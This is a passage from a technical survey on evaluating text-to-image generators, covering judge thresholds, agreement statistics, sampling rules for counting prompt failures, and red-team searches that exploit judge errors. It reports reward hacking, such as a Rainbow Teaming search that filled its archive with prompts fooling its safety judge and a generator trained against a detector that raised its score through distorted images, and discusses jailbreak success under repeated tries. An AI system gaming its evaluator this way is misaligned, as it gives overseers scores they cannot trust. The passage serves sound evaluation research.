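Li and colleagues ran YOLO11s, a small object detector trained on COCO photographs, on 1,561 of Qwen-Image's pictures of phones, chairs and traffic lights. People passed 96.03% of the pictures. With a fixed threshold of 0.25, the detector passed 82.45%, and its agreement with the human judgments, measured by kappa, was 0.294. With a separate threshold for each object (0.50 for phones, 0.25 for chairs and 0.75 for traffic lights), it passed 92.89%, and kappa rose to 0.519.

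From these rates and kappas, we can calculate how many errors of each kind the detector made. At the fixed threshold of 0.25, it made 217 false alarms and missed 5 failures. With the separate, tuned thresholds, it made 64 false alarms and missed 15 failures. About four in five of the failures it reported at the fixed threshold were therefore correct pictures, and more than half still were after tuning.

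The threshold for chairs did not change, so the improvement came entirely from raising the other two. Raising the threshold added false alarms in the invented example, but in a counting task it can also remove them. As with GenEval, a low threshold lets in extra boxes and a high one drops partly hidden objects, so the best threshold for counting has to balance the false alarms from both errors, as well as the misses.

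The tuned result is too favourable to count as a fair test. Li and colleagues chose the three thresholds that gave the most correct counts on these same 1,561 images, and they describe the result as a diagnostic. With only three thresholds fitted to so many images, chance probably had little effect on their values. A bigger concern is that the thresholds suit how Qwen-Image draws phones and traffic lights, and may not suit another generator. The images were also easy for the detector, because its script skipped those rejected in an earlier round of labelling.

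### A small gap that hid large errors

Li and colleagues also trained a version of YOLO11s on 120 labelled images from the project and tested it on 1,080 others, from both generators. It passed 87.31% of the test images, while people passed 82.69%. The overall gap was 4.63 percentage points, but the results for the three objects were very different.

| Object | People pass | Detector passes | Gap in points | Kappa |
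|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 95.00% | 77.50% | −17.50 | 0.175 |
| Chairs | 99.72% | 88.89% | −10.83 | 0.044 |
| Traffic lights | 53.33% | 95.56% | +42.22 | 0.065 |
| All three | 82.69% | 87.31% | +4.63 | 0.016 |

The detector was too strict about phones and chairs and far too lenient about traffic lights, and these errors almost cancelled out in the average. The overall kappa of 0.016 means that its verdicts agreed with people's hardly more often than they would by chance. The published figures imply that people failed 187 of the 1,080 images, and that the detector failed 26 of those plus 111 that people had passed. A red team using this detector would therefore have counted roughly the right number of failures but misidentified most of them.

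The detector went wrong on traffic lights because it could not reject an image as uncountable. On the images that people considered countable, it gave the right number 98.44% of the time. The rules defined a traffic light as one pole with one vertical signal head, so an image with several heads on a pole had to fail even if every light was easy to see. FLUX.2-dev often drew such poles, and people accepted only 15.56% of its traffic-light images as countable, compared with 87.78% for Qwen-Image.

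Many users who asked for three traffic lights would probably accept a pole with two heads on it. Under a looser rule, FLUX.2-dev would do better and the detector's gap would be smaller, so the 42 points measure a mismatch between the detector and this particular rule. The mismatch is still a serious problem for a tester, because the detector can't be set to apply the rule. Its confidence threshold affects only which lights it counts, so changing the threshold can't make it fail a picture for having two heads on one pole.

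### Twenty ways to ask a language model

For the main part of the audit, Li and colleagues used five open multimodal language models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Google's Gemma family. They asked each model in four ways, for 20 configurations in total. The model either had to give a number or could also reject the image, and it answered either with or without first seeing some labelled examples. In all 20 configurations, they withheld the number of objects the prompt had requested.

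The average score is a poor guide to a judge's quality, as two configurations show. Both could reject images and had seen examples. Gemma 4 E4B's pass rate was 2.85 points below the human rate of 79.30%, and Qwen3.5-27B's was 1.05 points below. But Gemma agreed with the human labels much less than Qwen did, with a kappa of 0.277 compared with 0.764.

Giving a model the option to reject images can work much like changing a threshold. When Qwen3.5-27B was given examples, the option moved its pass rate from 5.96 points too high to 1.05 points too low and raised kappa from 0.656 to 0.764. But the share of countable images it counted correctly fell from 96.50% to 93.24%, partly because it rejected some of them. The Gemma models gained much less, and kappa fell slightly for one of them when it was given examples.

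Small technical details, such as where example pictures appear in the input, can matter as much as the choice of model. On 228 images, Qwen3.5-9B had a kappa of 0.691 without examples. With examples it fell to 0.334, because the software had put all the example pictures before the text, away from their labels. The examples made little difference in three other arrangements of the same input that kept each picture next to its label. A report that gave only the model's name and the wording of the question would omit this detail.

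Accuracy on individual yes-or-no questions can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B about each possible number separately, for example whether a dresser had exactly four drawers, then whether it had exactly five. It answered 97.11% of these questions correctly. But each image involved about five questions, and the model had to get them all right to accept only the correct number. It did so for 90.44% of the images, but for only 63.33% of the dressers.

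Larger commercial models had similar difficulties. On clovers and traffic lights, with examples and the option to reject, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.522 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.432. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets correctly in 59.92% of the countable clover images, and Claude in 56.96%. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 26.67 points too low for clovers and 10.56 points too high for traffic lights. These errors partly offset each other, so the overall gap was only 4.33 points. Both models are from 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

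### How the judges changed the comparison

People passed 92.02% of Qwen-Image's pictures and 66.58% of FLUX.2-dev's, a difference of 25.44 points. All 20 configurations reduced this difference. The least distorting one reduced it by 7.54 points. The most distorting one, Gemma 4 E4B with examples and the option to reject, reduced it by 25.00 points to 0.44, even though its overall pass rate was only 2.85 points too low.

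Li and colleagues define the distortion as

D = [A(g₁) − A(g₂)] − [H(g₁) − H(g₂)]

where A is the judge's pass rate for a generator, H is the human pass rate, and g₁ and g₂ are the two generators. If a judge is too lenient by the same amount for both, D is zero and the comparison is safe. D is large when the judge's errors favour one generator, as they did here because most of the judges passed FLUX.2-dev's traffic lights.

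The ranking of a third generator, Z-Image, also depended on the judge. People ranked it second, at 71.32%, 4.74 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev. Li and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.5-4B, to judge all three generators in the same four ways, and each time it scored FLUX.2-dev higher than Z-Image, by 3.07 to 6.40 points. Its scores for Z-Image were within 2.63 points of the human rate, but its scores for FLUX.2-dev were 5.44 to 11.23 points too high.

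This reversal depends on the traffic lights. Without them, people and the judge both rank FLUX.2-dev ahead of Z-Image. The human ranking is also uncertain beyond these prompts. When Li and colleagues accounted for the choice of prompts, the interval for Z-Image's lead ran from −4.39 to 14.12 points, which includes zero. The audit shows that a judge can reverse a ranking on a fixed set of prompts, but it does not establish which generator counts better in general.

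### Defaults, tuning and separate thresholds

The simplest threshold is a default, such as the 0.25 in the audit. Nobody picked it to improve the result, but it may suit the images badly. A fixed threshold also treats nearly equal scores differently. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *NumBench*, a benchmark that asks for up to 100 objects, that a threshold of 0.5 counts a detection at 0.51 in full and ignores one at 0.49.

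They replaced it with a threshold that depends on how many objects the prompt asks for. The threshold is 0.7 for up to three objects, falls steadily to 0.3 at ten, and stays at 0.3 beyond that. It is lower for larger numbers because detectors give lower confidence scores to small objects in a crowd. Before applying the threshold, they adjusted the confidence scores of three detectors using a separate set of 5,000 images. Each detection above the threshold then adds its confidence score to the total instead of adding 1.

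This softens the cut-off but creates other problems. Three clear cats with a confidence of 0.8 each add up to 2.4 cats, so a perfect picture loses a fifth of its score. And since the threshold depends on the request, the same picture can get a higher cat count when the prompt asks for ten than when it asks for three. Wadhwa and colleagues say that the result is an evaluation score and should not be used as an independent count. When they scored the same detector output with both rules, the average difference was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1 for prompts with one kind of object and a count of up to 25. Replacing the three detectors with any one of them changed the overall score by at least 0.10, so the choice of detector mattered more than the counting rule.

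Another way is to tune the threshold to human labels. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*. They added nonsense words to a prompt to make the model draw a different object, such as a cabin in a forest instead of a backpack. The judge classified each picture as matching the original caption, the new one or neither. Three volunteers labelled 200 images, and their majority vote served as the reference.

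For CLIP, the image counted as a successful swap if its score for the new caption was above 1 − γ and its score for the original one was below γ. Shahgir and colleagues picked the γ with the highest F1. It was 0.0034 for one version of CLIP and 0.0341 for another, so a threshold tuned for the first would have been ten times too strict for the second. Even with the best γ, the better of the two versions judged only about 62% of the images correctly. InstructBLIP, a model that answered whether the image matched the caption, judged about 79% correctly. Tuning the threshold can't add information that the score lacks. Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP for the rest of the study.

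A third approach uses different thresholds for different questions. GenEval sets a higher threshold for counting than for presence. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) sets both lower than GenEval does, at 0.03 for presence and 0.5 for counting. It tests whether generators obey prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". The image must still contain a bench, because otherwise a generator could pass by leaving it out.

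A detection scoring as low as 0.03 is enough to count the bench as present. If no detection reaches 0.5, the program keeps the strongest one so that it can check the material. If more than one reaches 0.5, the image fails for having too many benches, so a second bench scoring 0.4 doesn't count against it. Both thresholds make the image more likely to pass.

Overall, on 600 images with three human labels each, the benchmark's judge passed 36.8% and people passed 34.3%. The judge passed 46 images that people failed, and failed 31 that people passed. Its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.720. This was higher than the 0.656 between one annotator and the majority of the other two, and close to the 0.743 of Qwen3-VL-32B, the best language model tested.

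Other cut-offs in the same judge can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the prompt contains a negation. To decide whether one object is in front of another, the program requires a minimum difference in estimated depth. If the difference is too small, it reports no relation, so a prompt for a horse in front fails and a prompt for a horse not in front passes. Of the negated depth statements that passed, 55.5% did so only because the program had found no relation. The colour cut-off has the opposite effect, because any colour that scores within 0.5 of the best match counts as present. This makes "a red cup" easier to pass and "a non-red cup" harder.

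Elfatairy and colleagues fitted the colour margin and the cut-offs for spatial relations to 140 of the 600 labelled images, but they do not explain why they chose 0.03 and 0.5. On those 140, kappa was 0.732 with the new rules for relations and 0.564 with the old ones. Under the new rules, replacing an older detector with the current one raised kappa from 0.654 to 0.732. The rules seem to matter more than the detector here, but the comparison favours the rules because the researchers fitted them to these images. The kappa of 0.720 in the main result is probably a little high too, because its 600 images include these 140.

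### Reading kappa across studies

Kappa depends partly on what share of the images are good, so the kappas of 0.720 for the judge in NegT2IBench and 0.519 for the tuned detector in the audit aren't enough to conclude that the judge is much better. People passed 34.3% of the images in NegT2IBench and 96.03% in the audit.

The NegT2IBench judge fails 15% of the images that people pass and passes 12% of the images that people fail. If it kept those error rates on a generator whose images people pass 93% of the time, kappa would fall to about 0.39, and false alarms would make up 69% of the failures it reported, compared with 8% in the original study. A tester needs to know the error rates as well as kappa to tell whether a judge is good enough for a particular generator.

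### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the tester can correct the failure rate instead of searching for a perfect threshold. Let θ be the true failure rate and p the reported one. Let q₁ be the share of real failures that the judge reports, and q₀ the share of correct images that it passes. Then p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), because reported failures are either real ones or false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

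θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the invented example at a threshold of 0.3, p is 0.18, q₁ is 8/10 and q₀ is 80/90. The formula gives the true rate, 10%, at this threshold and at the other two. Statisticians have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval.

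The correction is exact in the example because the error rates come from the same images it corrects. In practice, they come from a separate, smaller set of human labels. If the estimate of q₀ from that set had been 0.85 instead of 0.89, the corrected failure rate would have been 4.6% instead of 10%. When failures are rare, a small error in estimating how often the judge rejects good images changes the corrected failure rate a lot.

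*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens if the judge barely separates passes from failures. The denominator is 0.69 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.38 at 0.1, so the correction is least stable at 0.1, the threshold whose raw rate was closest to the truth. Reusing the error rates for another generator assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both, which was clearly not true for the traffic lights in the audit.

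### What a sensitivity sweep should report

A sensitivity sweep repeats the scoring with different thresholds to see how much the result depends on them. Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) did this for *ABACUS*, a benchmark for image-editing programs. Its judge compares the pictures before and after an edit to find new objects, and normally counts one only if two detectors confirm it. They varied five thresholds and compared the judge's counts with people's on 600 images. Four of the thresholds had no real effect on the agreement, and the fifth changed it only slightly, by at most 0.03.

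Changing the judge had a far larger effect than changing the thresholds. A single detector matched people's counts on 28% of the images, a language model on 55%, and the full system on 82%. However, the sweep varied only five thresholds for how the system finds and matches objects, not the two detectors' own confidence thresholds.

For each threshold, the tester should report false alarms and misses separately, alongside the human pass rate, and break the results down by object and by generator. A single curve of failure rate against threshold would not have exposed the problems in the audit. The report should also state whether the conclusion changes with the threshold, for instance whether two generators swap ranks. Li and colleagues recommend publishing D with its interval for each comparison that a benchmark is meant to settle. If the interval is wider than the error the tester can accept,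 the comparison is unresolved.

Testers should use different images to pick a threshold than to test it. Varying the judge is also worthwhile, since two thresholds on the same detector share its blind spots. None of this requires new images if the tester saves the detector's raw scores, as Wadhwa and colleagues did to compare their two counting rules.

Rescoring the saved images from an automated search measures only part of the threshold's effect on the score, because the judge's verdicts also guided the search. To measure how the threshold affects the search itself, the tester has to rerun the search with the other threshold and have people check what each run finds.

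## How often must a prompt fail before it counts?

The confidence threshold determines whether a single image fails, and the failure-rate threshold determines how many of a prompt's images must fail before the prompt itself counts as a failure. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the verdict on a prompt depends partly on luck, because a tester sees only a few of the images the prompt can produce, and other seeds would have given different ones.

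### The rules in use

Some testers fix a failure rate in advance. For SAGE's results, Liu and colleagues counted an embedding as a failure if more than 80 of its 100 images failed, and a prompt in ordinary words if more than 10 did. Chen and colleagues used 25 images and, for a prompt that names only an object, required a success rate below 80%, which means at least 6 failures. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models*, had people judge four images per prompt and called the prompt a bug if its pass rate was below 75%, meaning at least two images failed. *Diffusion Lens* (2024), which studied the causes of failures, focused on prompts that failed in at least 75% of cases.

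Other testers need only one failure in a fixed number of tries. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell this way, with three images at a time. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (2024) also accepts any failure in three images, but it then generates five more and uses 60%, a majority of three out of five, as a reference line for a strong result.

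The table shows how likely a prompt is to count as failing under each rule if its true failure rate is 5%, 20% or 50%. The figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in a set of independent images.

| Rule | True rate 5% | True rate 20% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| At least 1 of 30 | 79% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
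| At least 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 18% | 69% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 50% |
| At least 6 of 25 | 0.1% | 38% | 99.8% |
| More than 10 of 100 | 1.1% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| More than 80 of 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

A prompt that fails one time in five will almost certainly count under two of these rules and is very unlikely to count under two others. The result depends on the number of images as well as the threshold. With four images, a prompt that fails half the time is still not counted in 31% of tests.

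The choice can also change which generator looks worse. Mi and colleagues found more bugs in Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, than in SDXL, from 2023, even though Stable Diffusion 3 had a higher average pass rate. They explain that many of its prompts passed at least half the time but less than three quarters, while SDXL tended to do either very well or very badly. With four images per prompt, prompts in that range have exactly two failures, so a rule requiring three would have excluded them and might have reversed the order.

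The right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the cause of a failure needs prompts that fail nearly every time, as in *Diffusion Lens*. For a user who gets one picture, the relevant measure is the failure rate itself. A user who gets four pictures and keeps the best gets a bad result only when all four fail, which happens 6% of the time for a prompt that fails half the time.

### Why SAGE's threshold dropped to 10%

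Liu and colleagues loosened the threshold for counting a prompt as a failure because their judge checked only whether the key object was present. When several images lacked the object, many of the others tended to be wrong in ways the judge could not detect. If a cat was missing from ten of 100 images, for example, many more than ten were likely to be wrong.

A 10% threshold is a sensible allowance for a weak judge, which may pass images it should fail. A perfect judge would fail those images too, so it doesn't need the allowance, and neither do the three people who scored each image against the whole prompt. Yet the published definition of a successful search applies the same threshold to human verdicts. The 59.8% of runs that succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore includes any run where people judged that 11 of the prompt's 100 images failed.

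A stricter rule could lower that figure, and the average failure rate of 67.5% among the successful prompts limits what the new figure could be. If a prompt had to fail more than half the time to count, at least 35% of the successful prompts would still qualify. That minimum is reached when those prompts always fail and the others fail exactly half the time. The search success rate would then be between 21% and 59.8%. At a threshold of 80%, it could be no higher than 49%.

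By the same arithmetic, the simpler greedy search has a success rate of at most 3.1% at a threshold of 50%, because the prompts counted as successes made the image model fail only 29.5% of the time on average. SAGE therefore still beats that search at the stricter threshold, though SAGE's reported success rate depends on the loose one.

### What the plainest prompt does

A failure rate of 10% is meaningful only if the generator normally fails less often. The nearest thing to a baseline is a test by Liu and colleagues, who made 5,000 images of each of five objects using the simplest template and random seeds. The share of unrelated images was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE, all generators from 2021 or 2022.

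Under the 10% rule, again with 100 images, a plain prompt with the 2.7% failure rate would count as a failure less than once in 10,000 tests. At 9.2%, it would count in 31% of tests through sampling luck alone, and at 50.5% it would count practically every time. On GLIDE, the older model, a search could therefore succeed with such an object without adding any words, while on Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same threshold requires a real change in the failure rate.

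These rates are not a matched baseline for the main experiment, because SAGE had ranked the five objects as fragile and only the car is also among the 20 objects in the main runs. The rates are also averages, so one object that failed very often could account for much of a total. If the plain prompts for all 20 objects had failed half the time on GLIDE, nearly every prompt search should have succeeded. Only 70.7% did, so most of those objects probably had lower failure rates than the fragile five.

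A matched baseline would generate 100 images for each of the 20 objects using the plain template and apply the same rule. It would show how many runs started from a prompt that already met the rule. A second control could extend the template with words picked at random from the language model's suggestions, because a longer prompt gives the generator more to get wrong. Only improvement over both controls should count as the search's contribution.

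Chouldechova and colleagues conclude from tests of language models that a new attack method scored on repeated tries should have to beat simply repeating the plain request. An earlier comparison had given 17 attack methods about 50 tries each on Llama 2 7B Chat but had sent the plain requests only once, and 31% of those succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

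### One failure in k tries

The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. If a prompt fails with probability p, each image is correct with probability 1 − p. If the images are independent, all k of them are correct with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

P(at least one failure in k images) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a prompt fails 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 30 images is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). For the same generator, a tester could therefore report either that 79% of such prompts "succeeded" or that 5% of their images failed.

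Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% success rate that grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They add that the formula behind this figure requires independent tries and a fixed rate for each request, so it may not describe a search that rewrites the prompt as it goes. It still gives a useful minimum for such a search. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* allows 20 rounds of three images each. If one failure in any round is enough, a method that kept reusing one prompt with a 5% chance of failure per image would succeed 95% of the time.

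Prompts also differ in how often they fail, so one kind of score cannot be converted into the other. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, scored tests of the same systems both by the share of 30 images that failed and by whether any of the 30 did. The first method gave 0.95% in one test and 14.9% in another, while the second gave 24.2% and 89.5%. If all the prompts in a test had the same failure rate, the formula would predict 24.9% and 99.2% for the second method. The first prediction is close, but the second is too high, presumably because some prompts failed often and accounted for many of the failures, while others hardly failed at all.

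The any-of-k score can also rise while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of a language model's answers, about 20% of single tries succeeded at most settings. But the any-of-49 score rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

The any-of-k rule is still a valid way to test whether the generator can produce a certain failure at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproduced failure settles this question, which no run of clean results can do. The rule becomes misleading when a report omits k or when readers mistake the result for the share of bad images.

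### What 25 images can show

Suppose 5 of 25 images fail. The estimated failure rate is 20%, but a prompt with a lower or higher true rate could easily have given the same result. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of images and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

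For 5 failures in 25 images, the interval runs from about 9% to 39%. With 20 failures in 100 images it narrows to between 13% and 29%, and with 100 in 500 to between 17% and 24%. Halving the width takes about four times as many images.

Smaller samples give a very imprecise estimate of a single prompt's failure rate. Two failures in four images are compatible with any true rate from 15% to 85%. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* makes one image per prompt with current generators such as Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2. If that image fails, the result is compatible with any true rate from 21% to 100%.

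The same uncertainty applies to SAGE's 10% rule. A prompt with 11 failures in 100 images just qualifies, but the interval for its failure rate is 6% to 19%. A tester who wanted the whole interval above 10% would need at least 16 failures.

Even if none of 25 images fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% with 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to keep the risk of missing a 1% failure rate below 5%. The calculation is for sets of different prompts, but it also works for images from one prompt if the seeds are independent.

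That condition is easy to break by using the same 25 seeds for every prompt. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), the seeds that produced the right number of objects more often also seemed to do so for kinds of objects that weren't used to select them. An unlucky set of seeds could therefore make many prompts look worse at once, and adding prompts would not average out the error. Reusing seeds does help when comparing two wordings of one prompt, because neither wording then has the advantage of better seeds.

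### FailureAtlas's sampling check

Chen and colleagues argue that 25 images per combination are enough. They tracked the average change in the success rate as they added images, using 100,000 combinations for each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo. This change leveled off after about 15 images. Beyond 25, further images changed the rate by an average of less than 0.58 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than 0.46 for SDXL Turbo.

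Twenty-five images per combination are enough to estimate the averages, but not to support verdicts on individual combinations. For a combination that fails 20% of the time, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 8 points with 25 images. Across 100,000 combinations, these errors largely cancel, and the standard error of the average is about 0.03 points. Even one image per combination would give an average accurate to about a quarter of a point, but the verdict on any combination that fails about half the time would be little better than chance.

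The published description could also mean that Chen and colleagues measured the change for each combination separately and then averaged the sizes of those changes. A small average change would still prove little, because adding the 26th image can't move a combination's average by more than 3.8 points. That limit shrinks with every further image, so the curve would flatten even if the first 25 images had given a poor estimate.

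*VisualPrompter* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a benchmark of more than 1,000 prompts. Its average score barely changed across five random seeds, and the study calls the influence of seeds negligible. That is true of the average, but the seed could still affect whether an individual prompt passes, because opposite changes in different prompts cancel out in the average.

Individual verdicts must be reliable in FailureAtlas because it records each combination as a pass or a fail and skips everything below a fail. A prompt that names only an object should pass if its true failure rate is 15%, but it has a 16% chance of producing 6 or more failures in 25 images, which makes the search abandon the whole tree. If its true rate is 30%, it should fail, but it has a 19% chance of passing. Adding questions about attributes gives 50 or 75 answers per combination, but they still come from only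 25 independent images.

Errors near the threshold won't change Chen and colleagues' broad finding that Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on a large share of the combinations tested. But anyone acting on a particular error slice, for example by collecting training pictures of it, should first generate more images.

### Prompts that fail by luck

A search makes the uncertainty worse, because it tests many prompts and keeps the ones with the worst results. For example, a tester might make 25 images from each of 1,000 prompts and keep every prompt with at least 5 failures. If every prompt fails exactly 5% of the time, each has a 0.72% chance of qualifying, so about 7 will. Those prompts are no worse than the rest, but their measured failure rates average 21%, four times the true rate.

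The 7 prompts that qualify by luck matter more when there are few real failures. Suppose the tester adds 10 prompts that truly fail 30% of the time. About 9 of these will qualify, so 7 of the 16 prompts on the list will be there by luck. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on so many combinations that lucky entries were a small part of the total. They make up more of the list when a generator rarely fails on simple requests, because there are fewer real failures to find.

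Under a looser rule, more prompts that rarely fail will count. For example, if 1,000 prompts each produce a failure in 1% of images, and a prompt counts when at least one of three images is a failure, about 30 of the prompts will count.

Chance can also affect which words the search picks. The greedy search chose among about 100 candidate words at each step. If it made one image per word, and every word led to a failure 5% of the time, about five of the images would be failures. The search would then choose one of those five words, even though it was no more likely than the others to cause a failure. This may be one reason the greedy search did so badly. The final failure rates don't have this problem, because they come from new images made with the finished prompts.

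### Retesting on fresh seeds

The remedy is to retest every prompt on the list with seeds that weren't used to select it. If the 7 lucky prompts get 25 new images each and must again produce at least 5 failures, the expected number that stay on the list is 0.05. A prompt that truly fails 30% of the time has a 91% chance of staying on it. The tester should report the failure rate from the new images alone, because including the old ones would inflate it.

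*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* retested prompts that had produced at least one failure in three images, generating five new images for each. Prompts from existing methods mostly produced only one or two failures in the five new images, while prompts from the study's own method more often produced three or more. The analysis omits prompts that produced no failures in the retest, which matter most for detecting initial results that were due to luck. A prompt with a true failure rate of 5% would produce five clean images 77% of the time.

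Repeating the original seed is not a retest, and it may not even reproduce the original picture. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) fixed the prompt and seed for six generators and compared images made alone and in a batch, and on different graphics cards. Most pictures came out different but equally good, while some, including those for prompts with digits, were visibly worse in a batch. A tester who wants to document a particular failure should therefore save the image, along with the batch size and hardware. The retest should use the same settings as the search, because a different batch size could change the failure rate.

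Most prompts rarely fail, so generating 100 images from every one would be wasteful. Sampling in stages uses most of the images on prompts still in doubt. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 prompts that fail 5% of the time and the 10 that fail 30% of the time over three stages, each with new seeds.

| Stage | New images per prompt | Failures needed to stay | 5% prompts left | 30% prompts left |
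|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | At least 1 | 226 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 20 | At least 4 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 100 | More than 10 | 0.04 | 7.4 |

The whole procedure takes about 10,800 images, compared with 101,000 for testing every prompt 100 times. It keeps seven or eight of the ten real failures and almost certainly discards every prompt that failed only by chance. It loses the other two or three real failures mostly in the first stage, where a prompt's five images can easily all come out well. A tester who needs to catch them can make more images in that stage.

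The tester has to fix the number of images in the last stage in advance. Suppose the tester instead checks after every image, starting with the fifth, and stops as soon as at least 20% have failed. A prompt with a true failure rate of 5% then has a 23% chance of counting as a failure at the first check, and every later check gives it another chance.

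## Has the search found a fault in the generator or in the judge?

Retesting with new seeds removes prompts that failed by chance, but not prompts that failed because of a consistent error in the judge. If a judge does not recognise cats from behind, a prompt that makes the generator draw cats from behind will be scored as a failure with every seed. The tester will then report that the generator fails very reliably on this prompt, although it drew a cat every time.

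### Two ways to get a high failure score

Suppose the judge gives each image x a failure score s(x). Part of the score reflects what is wrong with the image, t(x), and the rest is the judge's error, e(x):

s(x) = t(x) + e(x)

A search looks for the largest score s. It can get there through a large t, when the cat is missing, or through a large e, when the judge fails to detect a cat that is there. The score doesn't distinguish the two, so the search ends up with whichever is easier to find. A weak generator often leaves out the cat, but a strong one rarely does, so the judge's errors become the easier way to a high score.

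A judge's accuracy on ordinary images does not carry over to the images a search selects. Suppose a generator always draws a cat when asked, and the judge overlooks one cat in 200. The judge is right about 99.5% of ordinary images. But a search that tries 1,000 images will find about five that the judge marks as failures, and it will return those images, all of which the judge got wrong.

A search that uses gradients can seek out such images instead of finding them by chance. It is well known that changes too small for a person to notice can change the label an image classifier gives. SAGE's gradient passes back through the judge before it reaches the generator, so it can point towards changes that make the judge mislabel the image but leave the cat intact.

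Searches without gradients can go wrong in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that met their objectives in unintended ways, describes a case from Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The first version scored each prompt by a judge's probability that the answer was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that the prompts became so unusual that the judge began to label safe answers as unsafe. The search kept these prompts, and its archive filled up with attacks that did not work.

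FailureAtlas could have a milder form of this problem, because its predictor learns from the judge's verdicts. If the judge misreads one kind of object, the predictor will move similar objects to the front of the queue.

Developers who train a generator against a judge have the opposite problem, because the generator can raise its score through faults the judge misses. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro to raise its score from an object detector. The score rose, but measures of image quality fell, and the pictures contained bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Newer systems still need protection against this. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a separate check for unrequested garbled text, because training against some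 judges had encouraged it.

### Seeds that hid the cat from the judge

SAGE's search over seeds, which changes only the starting noise, gives the clearest measurement of the problem. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE and a standard gradient attack 512 times each and counted the successes, first by the judge's verdicts and then by people's.

| Generator | Search | Success according to the judge | Success according to people |
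|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Standard attack | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Standard attack | 59.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the standard attack appeared to succeed in 329 runs, but people confirmed only 64 of these successes. About four in five were therefore errors by the judge, compared with about one in five for SAGE. The same judge scored both searches, so the difference must come from the images they produced. Most of the standard attacks ended at unlikely noise, which may well produce odd images that the judge misjudges.

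The judge's figures for SAGE also don't show how the generators differ. The judge rated the search as always successful on Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd and GLIDE, which would make all three look equally fragile. When people judged the results, the search succeeded least often on DeepFloyd and most often on GLIDE, the oldest of the three. Because the same judge guided the search, its perfect score mainly shows that the search optimised successfully.

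### Outlines instead of fur

SAGE's judge is an ensemble of models that includes several Vision Transformers (a common type of image classifier) and the object detector Detectron2. It also includes DAT, which had the best result at the time on ImageNet-C, a test that uses blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs.

Adding up the models' probabilities makes the judge harder to mislead. If three models each give the cat a probability of 0.9, the total is 2.7, and a change that reduces one model's probability to zero still leaves 1.8. But the search is rewarded for that drop, so it can work on the models one at a time, and it will succeed if they all share a weakness.

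Liu and colleagues found that this first ensemble still missed objects after a drastic change of style and was still sensitive to adversarial noise. One reason is that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. In the same study, for example, classifiers mistook a meaningless image with a white texture and black spots for a Dalmatian.

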